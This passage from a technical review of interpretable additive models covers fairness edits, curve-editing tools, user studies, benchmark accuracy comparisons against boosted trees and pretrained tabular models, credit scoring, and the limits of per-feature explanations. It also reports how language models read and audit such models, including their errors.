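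The method fails if another feature carries the same information as race. If that feature is an exact copy, slow cyclic boosting gives each of the two about half of the effect, so zeroing the race curve leaves about half the gap. Real features are rarely exact copies, but several together can closely approximate one, a problem called concurvity. The effect of the edit also depends on how the model was trained. The greedy EBM that Chang and colleagues fitted to the COMPAS data already had a nearly flat race curve, so zeroing it would change almost nothing, even if other curves had absorbed the effect of race.

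Zeroing the race curve also cannot remove bias that is already in other features. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same behaviour, that group's records will show more earlier arrests, and the curve for earlier arrests will raise its members' scores. In a GA2M, an editor would also have to edit every heat map that includes race. The edit is better than dropping race from the training data, but a flat race curve is not evidence that a model is fair. Checking fairness requires comparing the edited model's scores and errors between groups.

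### Redrawing curves by hand

GAM Changer, described in *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), is an open-source tool for editing curves without writing code. A user can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, level it, set it to zero, or make it only rise or only fall. To make it only rise, the program finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to bins with more cases.

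After each edit, GAM Changer recalculates the model's accuracy for everyone or for a chosen group. It also shows which other features are unusually common among the people affected. Users can undo any edit, and the program keeps a log where they can record their reasons.

A physician on the team used it on an EBM that predicts whether a child will receive treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The data came from 26,564 children at one large hospital, and the model had an AUC of 0.865. The risk curve for body temperature peaked near 96°F (35.6°C) and dipped between 103°F and 104°F (about 39.4°C to 40°C). The physician knew of no biological reason for the peak and replaced it with a straight line. The dip may have reflected doctors waiting to see whether medicine would lower the fever, so the physician levelled it to avoid making these children look healthier than they were.

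The edits also reflected a preference for false alarms over missed cases. The model predicted a lower risk for children with extremely low blood pressure than for those with moderately low blood pressure. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample had such low readings, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician raised the predicted risk for these children anyway. Wang and colleagues point out that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there.

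The team also edited the pneumonia model by deleting the asthma term, smoothing the rise in risk between ages 81 and 87, and removing the drop in risk above age 100. Removing the drop affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, a disproportionate number of them women. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor test of an edit, because a serious mistake affecting 28 people would also barely change it.

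Wang and colleagues also tested the tool with seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and the media. Each had about an hour to explore and edit a model of loan repayment. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the tool an average of 6.1 for ease of use and 7.0 for enjoyment. But the participants had answered an advertisement on InterpretML's online forum and all used GAMs at work, so they were probably sympathetic to the tool. The researchers did not measure whether the participants' edits improved the model.

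The participants also disagreed about what to edit. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of these five removed the pattern anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another kept it, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. One participant worried that with such a tool "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

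People in industry already make similar corrections by other means. Participants in finance said they had to remove odd patterns because American lenders must explain rejections to applicants. One participant had built a system that automatically smoothed curves and made them rise or fall steadily, and said this had improved accuracy in use. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance. Studies like this are the evidence most needed to support editing, because only results from actual use can show whether an edit helps patients.

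### How well do people read the plots?

Doctors can read individual plots fairly well. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann et al., 2020), 12 clinicians reviewed eight terms of a clinical model. They judged 83% of the statements about these terms correctly and mostly felt certain they had understood the terms, but they had more trouble with complicated ones.

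Users can also trust a model's curves too much or misread them, even when the curves describe the model exactly. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using InterpretML and SHAP to look for common problems in data and models, and ran a wider survey of 197. They found that data scientists often trusted the plots too much, and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

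Some plots are more tiring to read than others. Abdul and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, measured a curve's complexity by counting its visual chunks, roughly the stretches between changes of direction. They found that replacing some curves with straight lines could reduce the mental load without making the model less accurate.

*Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) compared five such measures. Its 57 participants rated, on a scale of 1 to 9, the mental effort of reading 144 curves from three types of GAM. The number of peaks and valleys alone explained 86.4% of the variance in the ratings. This can make boosted trees harder to read, because their curves often have many small peaks and valleys caused by noise.

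However, the study measured how hard the curves felt to read, not how well people understood them. Kruschel and colleagues also removed all labels, so participants could not use their knowledge of the subject. They excluded 26 of their 83 recruits for getting at least one of five questions about line charts wrong. If almost a third of recruits can't answer all five correctly, many people affected by a model's decisions will need help with its curves.

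Seeing the curves also does little to make people use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals, with a bonus for accuracy. All knew that a GAM was available and that its average error was 80 bicycles. About half also saw its six curves. Some participants had to accept or reject the model's predictions as they were, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and the rest could change them freely.

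Bohlen and colleagues found that people were significantly more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions. Seeing the curves had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. This comparison is based on the 180 participants who had to choose whether to use the model, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Of the 68 participants who predicted better than the model, 67 had access to its predictions. People can therefore improve on a GAM's output, but the study does not show that the curves help them do it.

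Willingness to use a model is also a poor measure of whether its curves are useful, because a reader who finds a serious error in a curve should become less willing to use the model.

In the 2026 user study of CALM, the model with several curves per feature, participants got 34% of questions right with a GA2M's plots, while the clinicians got 83%. This is probably mainly because the tasks differed. The clinicians judged statements about one term at a time, while the CALM participants had to work out how a prediction changes when one feature's value changes, which can require reading a curve and several heat maps. Checking a single curve for odd patterns is closer to what the clinicians did, so people are probably better at finding errors in one curve than at predicting what the whole model will do.

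### Language models as readers

A language model can also check the curves. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, converted each curve of a pneumonia EBM into a text list of intervals, with the curve's height and error range in each. They gave GPT-4 one curve at a time and asked it to point out anything surprising. GPT-4 flagged negative albumin levels, which are physically impossible, and a fall in risk at extremely high heart rates. It also flagged a fall in risk at high creatinine levels, which normally indicate kidney problems, and gave too few patients or more intensive care as possible explanations.

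GPT-4 also made a basic mistake that the researchers missed. They asked it for the average risk of an 82-year-old patient. The age curve is at +0.29 for that age, and GPT-4 converted this number into a probability of 57.2%, which the paper calls correct. But +0.29 is only the contribution of age, and GPT-4 left out the intercept. About 11% of the patients in this dataset died, so the answer should be roughly 14%.

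Language models can invent findings too. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it any model. It listed five, including lower mortality among smokers. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret.

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, measured basic reading skills on 31 curves from several datasets.

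| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the curve's height at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

They also checked whether GPT-4's answers came from the curves or from its training data. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 correctly reported that being male now raised the predicted chance of survival, and added that this was counterintuitive.

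These scores are out of date, and a few lines of code can do all three tasks without error. Language models are more useful for their background knowledge, which helps them judge whether a jump or fall in a curve makes sense. The evidence for this from GPT-4 is thin. Bordt and colleagues report that one clinician rated the comment about creatinine as accurate and potentially useful.

The text that a language model receives must also match the model that makes the predictions. One design in *Agentic-imodels*, a 2026 project that develops models for AI agents to read, breaks this rule. In one example, the text shows a linear equation with a slope of 1.54 for a feature, while a hidden EBM captures a bend in that feature's effect. An agent that reads only the equation cannot find an error in the bend.

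The strongest test of a current language model as an auditor, in Liu and Yang's (2026) *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, did not use curves. GPT-6 Astra could send patient data to a prediction model and see its predictions, but could not look inside it. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial (two each of logistic regression, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks). They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each: too low a predicted risk for a group of patients, a reversed effect of a known risk factor, or an artificial jump.

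It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and nearly always listed that flaw first. All three failures involved the same copy, a logistic regression with the smallest of the reversed effects. Large errors of these kinds are now easy to find even in a neural network, which weakens the argument that people need additive models to find them. But the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. An additive model is still much easier to repair, because an editor can change one curve without changing the others.

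GPT-6 Astra also reported many false or trivial problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described real but very small features of the model, while 15% of all 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in it. GPT-6 Astra reported the most problems in EBMs, an average of 22.5 per attempt, compared with 1.5 for logistic regression. Many of the EBM reports concerned small steps in the curves, which boosted trees always produce.

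Surprising patterns also rarely turned out to be discoveries. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, but only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Among the relationships that first passed a check against the training data, 33% held in the later patients, about the same as for an ordinary statistical search. Excluding duplicates, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's relationships passed both checks, and the statistical search also found 16 of these.

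## How much accuracy does the additive form cost?

An additive model predicts about as well as an unrestricted one on many tabular datasets, but much worse on some. The evidence favours the view that it loses accuracy wherever features interact, although in many datasets the interactions are too weak to matter much. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise the datasets where the loss is small, and write that NAMs suffer "little loss in prediction accuracy" on tabular data.

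### The NAM paper's comparison

Agarwal and colleagues split each of four datasets into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the five test scores. Neither the NAMs nor the EBMs had pair terms.

| Model | Intensive-care deaths, MIMIC-II (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | Californian house prices (RMSE) | FICO credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
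| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 ± 0.007 | 0.975 ± 0.010 | 0.728 ± 0.015 | 4.344 ± 0.056 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 ± 0.008 | 0.956 ± 0.004 | 0.720 ± 0.006 | 4.900 ± 0.113 |
| NAM | 0.830 ± 0.008 | 0.980 ± 0.002 | 0.562 ± 0.007 | 3.490 ± 0.081 |
| EBM | 0.835 ± 0.007 | 0.976 ± 0.009 | 0.557 ± 0.009 | 3.512 ± 0.095 |
| XGBoost (unrestricted) | 0.844 ± 0.006 | 0.981 ± 0.008 | 0.532 ± 0.014 | 3.345 ± 0.071 |
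| Deep network (unrestricted) | 0.832 ± 0.009 | 0.978 ± 0.003 | 0.492 ± 0.009 | 3.324 ± 0.092 |

On the fraud data, even logistic regression came within 0.006 of the best model, so the additive form could lose very little accuracy. On MIMIC-II, XGBoost beat the EBM by 0.009, but the deep network did slightly worse than the EBM. The loss of accuracy is clearer for the numerical targets, where the NAM's error was 5% higher than the deep network's on the FICO data and 14% higher on house prices.

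On the three datasets other than fraud, the NAM and the EBM still achieved between 70% and 84% of the improvement that the best unrestricted model made over linear or logistic regression.

House prices in this dataset are in units of $100,000, so the typical error was about $56,000 for the NAM and $49,000 for the deep network. (Agarwal and colleagues give the unit as a million dollars, but then even the deep network's typical error would be almost half a million dollars.)

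### Why house prices are harder

Much of the housing gap probably comes from location, which is split into two features, latitude and longitude. The NAM's longitude curve has sharp jumps near 122.5° and 118.5° west, roughly the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. But both lines also pass through places far from either city.

Near the latitude of Los Angeles, going west from about 117° to 118.5° takes you from San Bernardino to the beaches of Santa Monica. About one degree further north, it takes you from Barstow to Tehachapi, two small inland towns. A GAM has to add the same amount to the predicted price in both cases. Its latitude curve can lower the predictions for both northern towns, but it can't change the difference between them. The longitude curve is therefore a compromise between the steep rise towards Santa Monica and the much smaller change further north.

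A function of latitude and longitude together can treat the two cases separately. *BAM* measures how much pair terms help on this dataset and five others. The figures are for EBMs, except in the last column.

| Dataset | Without pairs | With pairs | Better of XGBoost and a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices (RMSE) | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Hourly bicycle rentals (RMSE) | 99.8 | 49.4 | 40.6 |
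| White wine quality (RMSE) | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| American incomes (AUC) | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

On house prices, adding pairwise terms closed the whole gap between the EBM and the best unrestricted model. The EBM could use every pair of features, so location may not account for all of the improvement. On bicycle rentals, pairs closed 85% of the gap, but the EBM still had 22% more error than the best unrestricted model. On wine quality, pairs closed about half of the gap. On the three datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM did at least as well as the unrestricted models even without pairs.

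Most models in this comparison ran with default settings, so tuning XGBoost might widen some of these gaps. The results still fit the second view, because the plain GAM lost the most accuracy on bicycle rentals, where the effect of the hour depends strongly on whether it is a working day.

### Comparisons across many datasets

A comparison on only a few datasets can show GAMs losing accuracy or not, depending on which datasets are chosen. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. Their study followed a smaller comparison of five GAMs and six common models on 12 datasets. They tuned every model, which took 68,500 training runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

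The word "strict" limits the finding, which contradicts the belief that only opaque models can be accurate but does not rule out a substantial loss of accuracy on some tabular datasets.

*TabArena*, a continually updated benchmark, gives a less favourable picture. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, with between 748 and 150,000 cases each. They ran 16 kinds of model, most of them with default settings and again with 200 random settings. The EBM's developers chose the range of settings for their own model. The strongest version of each model is usually an ensemble, a weighted average of models with different settings.

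TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on ten datasets out of 11. A random forest with default settings is assigned a rating of 1,000. The table shows a selection of the 2025 results. The average rank is out of 44 entries because most models appear in several versions. "Room for improvement" is how far the lowest error on a dataset was below the model's error, averaged over the datasets.

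| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned ensemble | Average rank, tuned ensemble | Room for improvement, tuned ensemble | Tuning time per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,569 | 8.5 | 6.4% | 6,565 s |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,532 | 9.9 | 8.3% | 417 s |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,432 | 1,489 | 11.6 | 7.6% | 1,658 s |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,229 | 1,446 | 13.4 | 9.1% | 693 s |
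| EBM | 1,202 | 1,292 | 20.6 | 14.4% | 1,332 s |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,201 | 25.0 | 14.9% | 373 s |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 | 35.6 | 30.6% | 47 s |

In a comparison of the best version of each model, the EBM came 11th of 16. The ratings imply that a tuned LightGBM beats a tuned EBM on about 80% of datasets, and that a tuned EBM beats a tuned linear model on about 90%.

Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so the "room for improvement" column is a better guide to how much the models differ in accuracy. It implies, very roughly, that the EBM's error is 7% higher than LightGBM's. For a yes-or-no target, TabArena defines error as 1 − AUC, so if LightGBM had an AUC of 0.85, the EBM would have about 0.84.

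The EBM's results were also uneven. With default settings, its average rank was almost the same as LightGBM's (24.9 against 24.8). Its harmonic mean rank, which gives extra weight to the datasets where a model does very well, was much better (13.2 against 22.0), but its room for improvement was worse (16.0% against 13.3%). It was therefore near the top on a few datasets and far behind on others, as one would expect if complicated interactions mattered in only some of them.

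### Pretrained models have raised the standard

Since 2025, the strongest competitors have been pretrained networks such as the newer versions of TabPFN, the model that GAMformer builds on. These networks normally need no further training on a new table.

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the official TabArena ranking from June 2026. The tuned EBM had an Elo of 1,272, compared with 1,433 for LightGBM and 1,673 for TabPFN-3 with default settings. Ratings depend on which models are included, so only the gaps are comparable between years. The EBM's gap to LightGBM had shrunk from 240 points to 161. Its listed tuning time had more than doubled, to 2,930 seconds per 1,000 cases, so the maintainers had probably rerun it with a newer version or different settings. The EBM's gap to the best single model had grown from 277 points to 401, which means it should beat TabPFN-3 on only about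 one dataset in 11.

The best models have improved again since then. The November 2026 ranking in *TabAbax* (2026) covers 99 methods on the same 51 datasets. The pretrained models Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 have ratings of about 1,950, while the tuned ensembles of LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are between 1,359 and 1,411. If the EBM is still about 160 points behind LightGBM, it should now beat the leading model on fewer than one dataset in 50.

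Pretrained models are also quick to apply. On graphics processors, TabPFN-3 took about five seconds per 1,000 cases to prepare and 0.6 seconds to predict, and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a preparation time of about two seconds for a rival, EXAONE-Tabular. On an ordinary processor, the 2025 version of EBM took 4.7 seconds per 1,000 cases to train with default settings and 0.04 seconds to predict. Tuning it took almost 300 times as long as training it once and raised its rating by only 90 points, so the default settings are a sensible place to start.

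Additive models used to have an advantage on small tables, where an unrestricted model can easily fit noise, but pretrained models have made that advantage less secure. According to Codesota, the top four single models on the 36 smallest TabArena datasets are all pretrained, and TabPFN-3 is 253 points ahead of LightGBM.

The accuracy gap between additive models and the best alternative has therefore widened, although additive models have not become less accurate. A hospital that was satisfied with an EBM's predictions in 2021 can still expect the same accuracy today, but it would now gain more by switching to the best alternative.

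### What makes a comparison fair?

The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on how well researchers tune the unrestricted model. Agarwal and colleagues tuned the NAMs and deep networks, used fixed settings from earlier work for the EBMs, and describe no tuning for XGBoost, which had an RMSE of 0.532 on house prices. In the experiments in *Neural Additive Experts*, XGBoost had an RMSE of 0.443 on the same dataset, while the EBM without pairs had 0.559, almost the same as in Agarwal and colleagues' paper. The EBM's error was thus 5% higher than XGBoost's in Agarwal and colleagues' paper and 26% higher in *Neural Additive Experts*.

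Poor settings can make additive models perform worse too. With pairwise terms, NODE-GAM matched the EBM on bicycle rentals in its own paper but not in *BAM*, where it ran without tuning or its usual data preprocessing. In *BAM* it also did worse than the EBM on house prices and wine quality, scoring 0.538 and 0.685, and these figures may understate its performance for the same reason.

A comparison should also specify whether the additive model has pair terms. EBMs include them by default, so TabArena's results for EBMs are mostly evidence about GA2Ms, and a plain GAM would probably rank lower. The tuned ensemble is even harder to read than a single EBM. For a numerical target, a weighted average of several EBMs is still an EBM, but it contains every pair that any of them uses. For a yes-or-no target, ensembles usually average the probabilities, so the log-odds are no longer an exact sum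 of curves and heat maps.

To measure how much accuracy the additive form loses on a particular table, one can train a plain GAM, a GA2M and a well-tuned unrestricted model on the same cases and compare them. The difference between the GAM and the GA2M shows how much accuracy the pairwise terms add. Any remaining gap between the GA2M and the unrestricted model may come from interactions among three or more features, from pairs that the GA2M left out, or from the unrestricted model's better fitting method.

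On MIMIC-II, XGBoost's lead of 0.009 over the EBM is about as large as the standard deviation of either model's score. The lead could still be real, because some test sets are harder for every model. If XGBoost had scored 0.009 higher on all five test sets, the difference would be quite reliable even though both scores varied. Papers should therefore report the difference on each test set, which separate averages and standard deviations don't show.

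Results also depend on how researchers choose the test cases. TabArena holds out random cases, so the test cases resemble the training cases. But a hospital that buys a model needs to know how well it works on patients from a hospital that wasn't in the training data. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 142 datasets that includes such tests, along with tests on later data and tables of up to a million cases. Pretrained models did best on small tables with random test cases, but tuned trees and ordinary neural networks were still ahead when the benchmark held out whole groups or the table was very large. None of the 11 models in the study was a GAM with learned curves, so the accuracy lost to additivity under these conditions is largely unknown.

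A difference in score matters only if it changes decisions. An AUC of 0.844 instead of 0.835 means that, among 1,000 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, the model ranks about nine more pairs correctly. If doctors act only when the predicted risk is above some threshold, most of these changes don't affect treatment. But for a company that values houses, an RMSE of 0.443 instead of 0.559 reduces the typical error by more than $11,000 per district, which is large enough to matter.

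A model can also score better on test data by using patterns that people would want to remove, such as the low risk for patients with asthma in the pneumonia data. Part of an unrestricted model's lead could come from similar patterns that nobody has found. A small lead is therefore a weak reason to give up a model that people can inspect, but a large one probably means the additive model is missing something real.

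### Credit scoring

Supervisors and the law expect banks to explain their models, so banks have to trade accuracy against interpretability openly. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) report in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* that logistic regression is still the dominant way to estimate a borrower's probability of default, largely because it is easy to interpret. The European Banking Authority advises banks to avoid unnecessary features, as well as complex models where simpler ones give similar results. But banks also have a financial reason to want better predictions. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%.

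The researchers tested how much accuracy the additive form loses on loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. About 20% of the borrowers defaulted. The models were trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. Splitting the loans by date is closer to how a bank would use a model than splitting them at random.

| Model, with all 87 features | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
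|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.665 | 0.339 |
| XGBoost | 0.669 | 0.344 |
| EBM | 0.674 | 0.352 |

The EBM was the most accurate, so additivity did not visibly reduce accuracy here. However, Schwartz and colleagues did not tune these models extensively, and a better-tuned XGBoost might have been more accurate. The three models were also very close in accuracy, and none ranked borrowers well. The information in the loan applications seems to limit accuracy much more than the form of the model does.

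To find a model that a supervisor could review, the researchers then ranked the features by their SHAP values in the XGBoost model and trained EBMs on the highest-ranked ones. Accuracy hardly improved beyond ten features. With 20 features, the EBM still had an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.664 for XGBoost. Adding nine pair terms raised the F1 score by at most 0.4%. The F1 score combines the share of defaults the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

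Schwartz and colleagues had another reason to leave the pairs out. In the heat map for loan size and income, people with high incomes and small loans appeared more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. They thought this went against financial sense, whereas the separate curves for loan size and income looked reasonable. But the heat map is only one part of the sum, so the model's total score could still be lower for a borrower with a high income and a small loan. Dropping the pairs avoids this difficulty and barely reduces accuracy for this lender, but it would roughly double the error for a company forecasting bicycle rentals.

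## Why do per-feature models fail when features act in groups?

A GAM has to give each feature a separate contribution, but in images and text a single feature means very little by itself. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and the brightness of one hardly helps to decide whether the photograph shows a dog. If the dog moves a little to the left, thousands of pixels change but the right answer stays the same. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but "good" is praise in "a good film" and part of a complaint in "not a good film".

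Additive models of pixels can work when the images are very regular. Kishimoto and colleagues' NAM classified most clothing images correctly, but the garments in those images are centred and about the same size, so a given pixel usually shows the same part of a garment or the background. Ordinary photographs lack this regularity, and pair terms help little there because the pixels of one photograph form about 1.26 billion pairs and two pixels are not much more informative than one.

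### Three features that matter only together

The clearest example is three-way parity. Three features can each be 0 or 1, all eight combinations are equally common, and the target is 1 if the number of ones is odd.

| x1 | x2 | Target if x3 = 0 | Target if x3 = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

A function of all three features predicts the target perfectly, but if only one or two of the features are known, the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The best GA2M therefore predicts 1/2 for every case, with three flat curves and three blank heat maps. FAST, the usual method for ranking pairs, would give every pair a strength of zero.

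Real relationships are rarely this extreme. If an outcome requires several conditions at once, each condition usually has some effect on the average too. Suppose the target is 1 only when every feature in a group is 1, and all combinations are again equally common. The best additive fit then explains the following shares of the variance:

| Features in the group | Single-feature curves | Added by pairs | Left unexplained |
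|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 5 | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| 10 | 1% | 4% | 95% |

A GA2M copes fairly well with groups of three features here, but captures almost nothing of a group of ten.

Large groups also matter in some tabular datasets. Radenovic and colleagues used a neural basis model to predict forest cover type from 54 features. It classified 73.7% of cases correctly with single-feature curves, 89.1% with pairs and 96.3% with groups of three, close to the 96.9% of an unrestricted neural network. But 54 features form 24,804 groups of three, and Radenovic and colleagues consider even one three-feature term too hard to visualise to be interpretable.

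### Separate credits for a joint effect

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, developed a mathematical argument that explanations of single features must fail in such cases. They revised it for publication in 2025. The later version is about self-attributing networks, which have the form

f(x) = θ1(x) · h1(features in G1) + ... + θm(x) · hm(features in Gm)

Each G is a group of features, and each h is a function of only the features in its group. The weights θ may depend on the whole input. Each product θ·h is one group's credit in the explanation.

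To test the credits, You and colleagues remove features by setting them to zero and compare the change in the target with the credits. For one input and one set S of features, they define two errors:

- **Deletion error:** the gap between the drop in the target when the features in S are removed and the total credit of all groups that contain any of them.
- **Insertion error:** the gap between the rise in the target when the features in S are added to an input of zeros and the total credit of the groups that lie entirely within S.

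The total error is the sum of these gaps, ignoring their signs, over every possible set S.

Take the product x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the target is 1, and give the two features credits a and b. Removing either feature, or both, lowers the target to 0. The total deletion error is therefore

|1 − a| + |1 − b| + |1 − a − b|

Three ways of dividing the credit all give the same total:

| a | b | Error, removing x1 | Error, removing x2 | Error, removing both | Total |
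|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No other choice of a and b does better. Since (1 − a) + (1 − b) − (1 − a − b) always equals 1, the three absolute values cannot add up to less than 1. A single group containing both features, with a credit of 1, has no error, because every removal affects that group and lowers the target by exactly 1.

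### How fast the error grows

You et al. extended this to products of more features (monomials). They used linear programming to compute a lower bound on the total deletion error for each number of features from 2 to 20, then fitted a curve to the results. The 2023 version states a theorem that the bound for d features is approximately e^(0.664d − 1.159). The theorem covers at most 20 features because the proof needs a separate computation for each number. The 2025 version presents the exponential growth as a conjecture.

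For products, we can confirm the conjecture by hand. All the features play the same role, so equal credits are at least as good as any others. If d is even, a credit of 2/d for each feature is optimal, and the total error is the number of ways to choose half of the features, minus 1. This error is 1 for two features, 5 for four and 184,755 for 20. When d is large, it nearly doubles with each extra feature.

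The total error grows exponentially mostly because the number of sets tested doubles with each extra feature. Twenty features have 1,048,576 sets, so the average error per set is about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for two features, and it keeps falling towards zero as the number of features grows.

Insertion tests are easy for a single product. If every feature gets zero credit, only the full set of features produces an error, so the total error is 1. You et al. therefore used a binomial, the sum of two products that share some features. They divided the features into three equal sets, A, B and C, and added the product of all features in A and B to the product of all features in B and C.

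The fitted curve for the smallest total insertion error is 4.778 + e^(0.198d + 1.332), or about 139 for 18 features. The curve is only approximate, since giving every feature zero credit results in a lower total, 128. Zero credit is also exactly right for all but 127 of the 262,144 feature sets. An explanation that credits nothing is useless, so a low insertion error is not enough to make an explanation good.

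The positive result is that groups can remove both kinds of error for any polynomial. You and colleagues prove that it is enough to have one group for each set of features that are multiplied together. Setting one feature to zero then removes exactly the terms that contain it, along with their credits. Three-way parity, for example, is

x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x1·x2 − 2·x1·x3 − 2·x2·x3 + 4·x1·x2·x3

so seven groups explain it without error. But parity of 20 features has 1,048,575 terms. The theorem guarantees that a grouped explanation exists, but the explanation may be far too long to read, and training may not find it.

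### Joint effects and correlation

You et al. blame correlated features for the problem, but their proofs do not involve correlation. Correlation describes how features vary together across many cases, whereas the proofs concern a single input and a target function. The problem arises because the features act jointly on the target. Even when two features are independent coin flips, separate credits for their product have a total deletion error of at least 1. If the target is x1 + x2, credits of 1 and 1 are exactly right at (1, 1), even if the two features are always equal. Correlation causes a different problem, concurvity. Dropping correlated features can reduce concurvity but does not help a GAM represent a product.

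The 2025 version also describes the bounds as the minimum error of a self-attributing network trained to compute the product. This is true for a GAM, where each deletion error is the difference between the model's prediction errors at two inputs (if each curve is measured from its height at zero). It isn't true for a network whose weights depend on the whole input, which can compute the product exactly by giving x1 a weight of x2 and x2 a weight of zero. Its credits at (1, 1) are then 1 and 0, so its total deletion error is still 1. For such networks, the bound limits how well the credits describe the effect of removing features, not how well the network predicts.

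The total error also counts every set of features equally, including sets that produce inputs that never occur in practice. In a photograph, most sets black out about half the pixels at random. In a table, setting a feature to zero may give an ordinary value, such as no earlier admissions, or an impossible one, such as a body temperature of 0. A doctor does not need an explanation to be accurate for impossible values. The parity example and the forest data are therefore better evidence against per-feature models, because there the models make errors on cases that do occur.

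### Fixed patches and short snippets

The simplest way to use groups in images is to choose them in advance. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces BagNet, which applies the same network to every small patch of a photograph. The network scores each patch for every class, such as "beagle" or "typewriter". BagNet then averages the scores over all the patches and picks the class with the highest average. Pixels can interact freely within a patch, but each patch contributes separately to the average, much as each feature contributes separately in a GAM.

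ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. BagNet's top five choices included the right class for 87.6% of images with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 by 17. Much of this task therefore depends on groups of neighbouring pixels rather than the picture's overall arrangement. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs into textures that kept local details but lost overall shapes. The accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary image network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder.

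BagNet adds up evidence from image patches without accounting for how the patches fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle, because the score does not depend on whether there is a frame or saddle between the wheels.

BagNet keeps one of the main advantages of a GAM. Its patch function is the same for every image, so researchers can search the whole dataset for the patches that count most towards a class. Brendel and Bethge found a pattern that per-pixel curves could not have revealed. BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in these photographs tend to hold the fish up.

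For text, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, use a single group of words chosen separately for each document. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary language model on the full texts, and use its attention weights or gradients to score the importance of each word.
2. Keep only the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage.
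3. Train a new classifier that sees nothing but these snippets.

The new classifier receives only the snippet, so the snippet contains everything the classifier used, even if the importance scores do not faithfully explain the first model. The table compares the best version of FRESH for each task with a model that receives the full text, using the F1 score averaged over the classes.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH |
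|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
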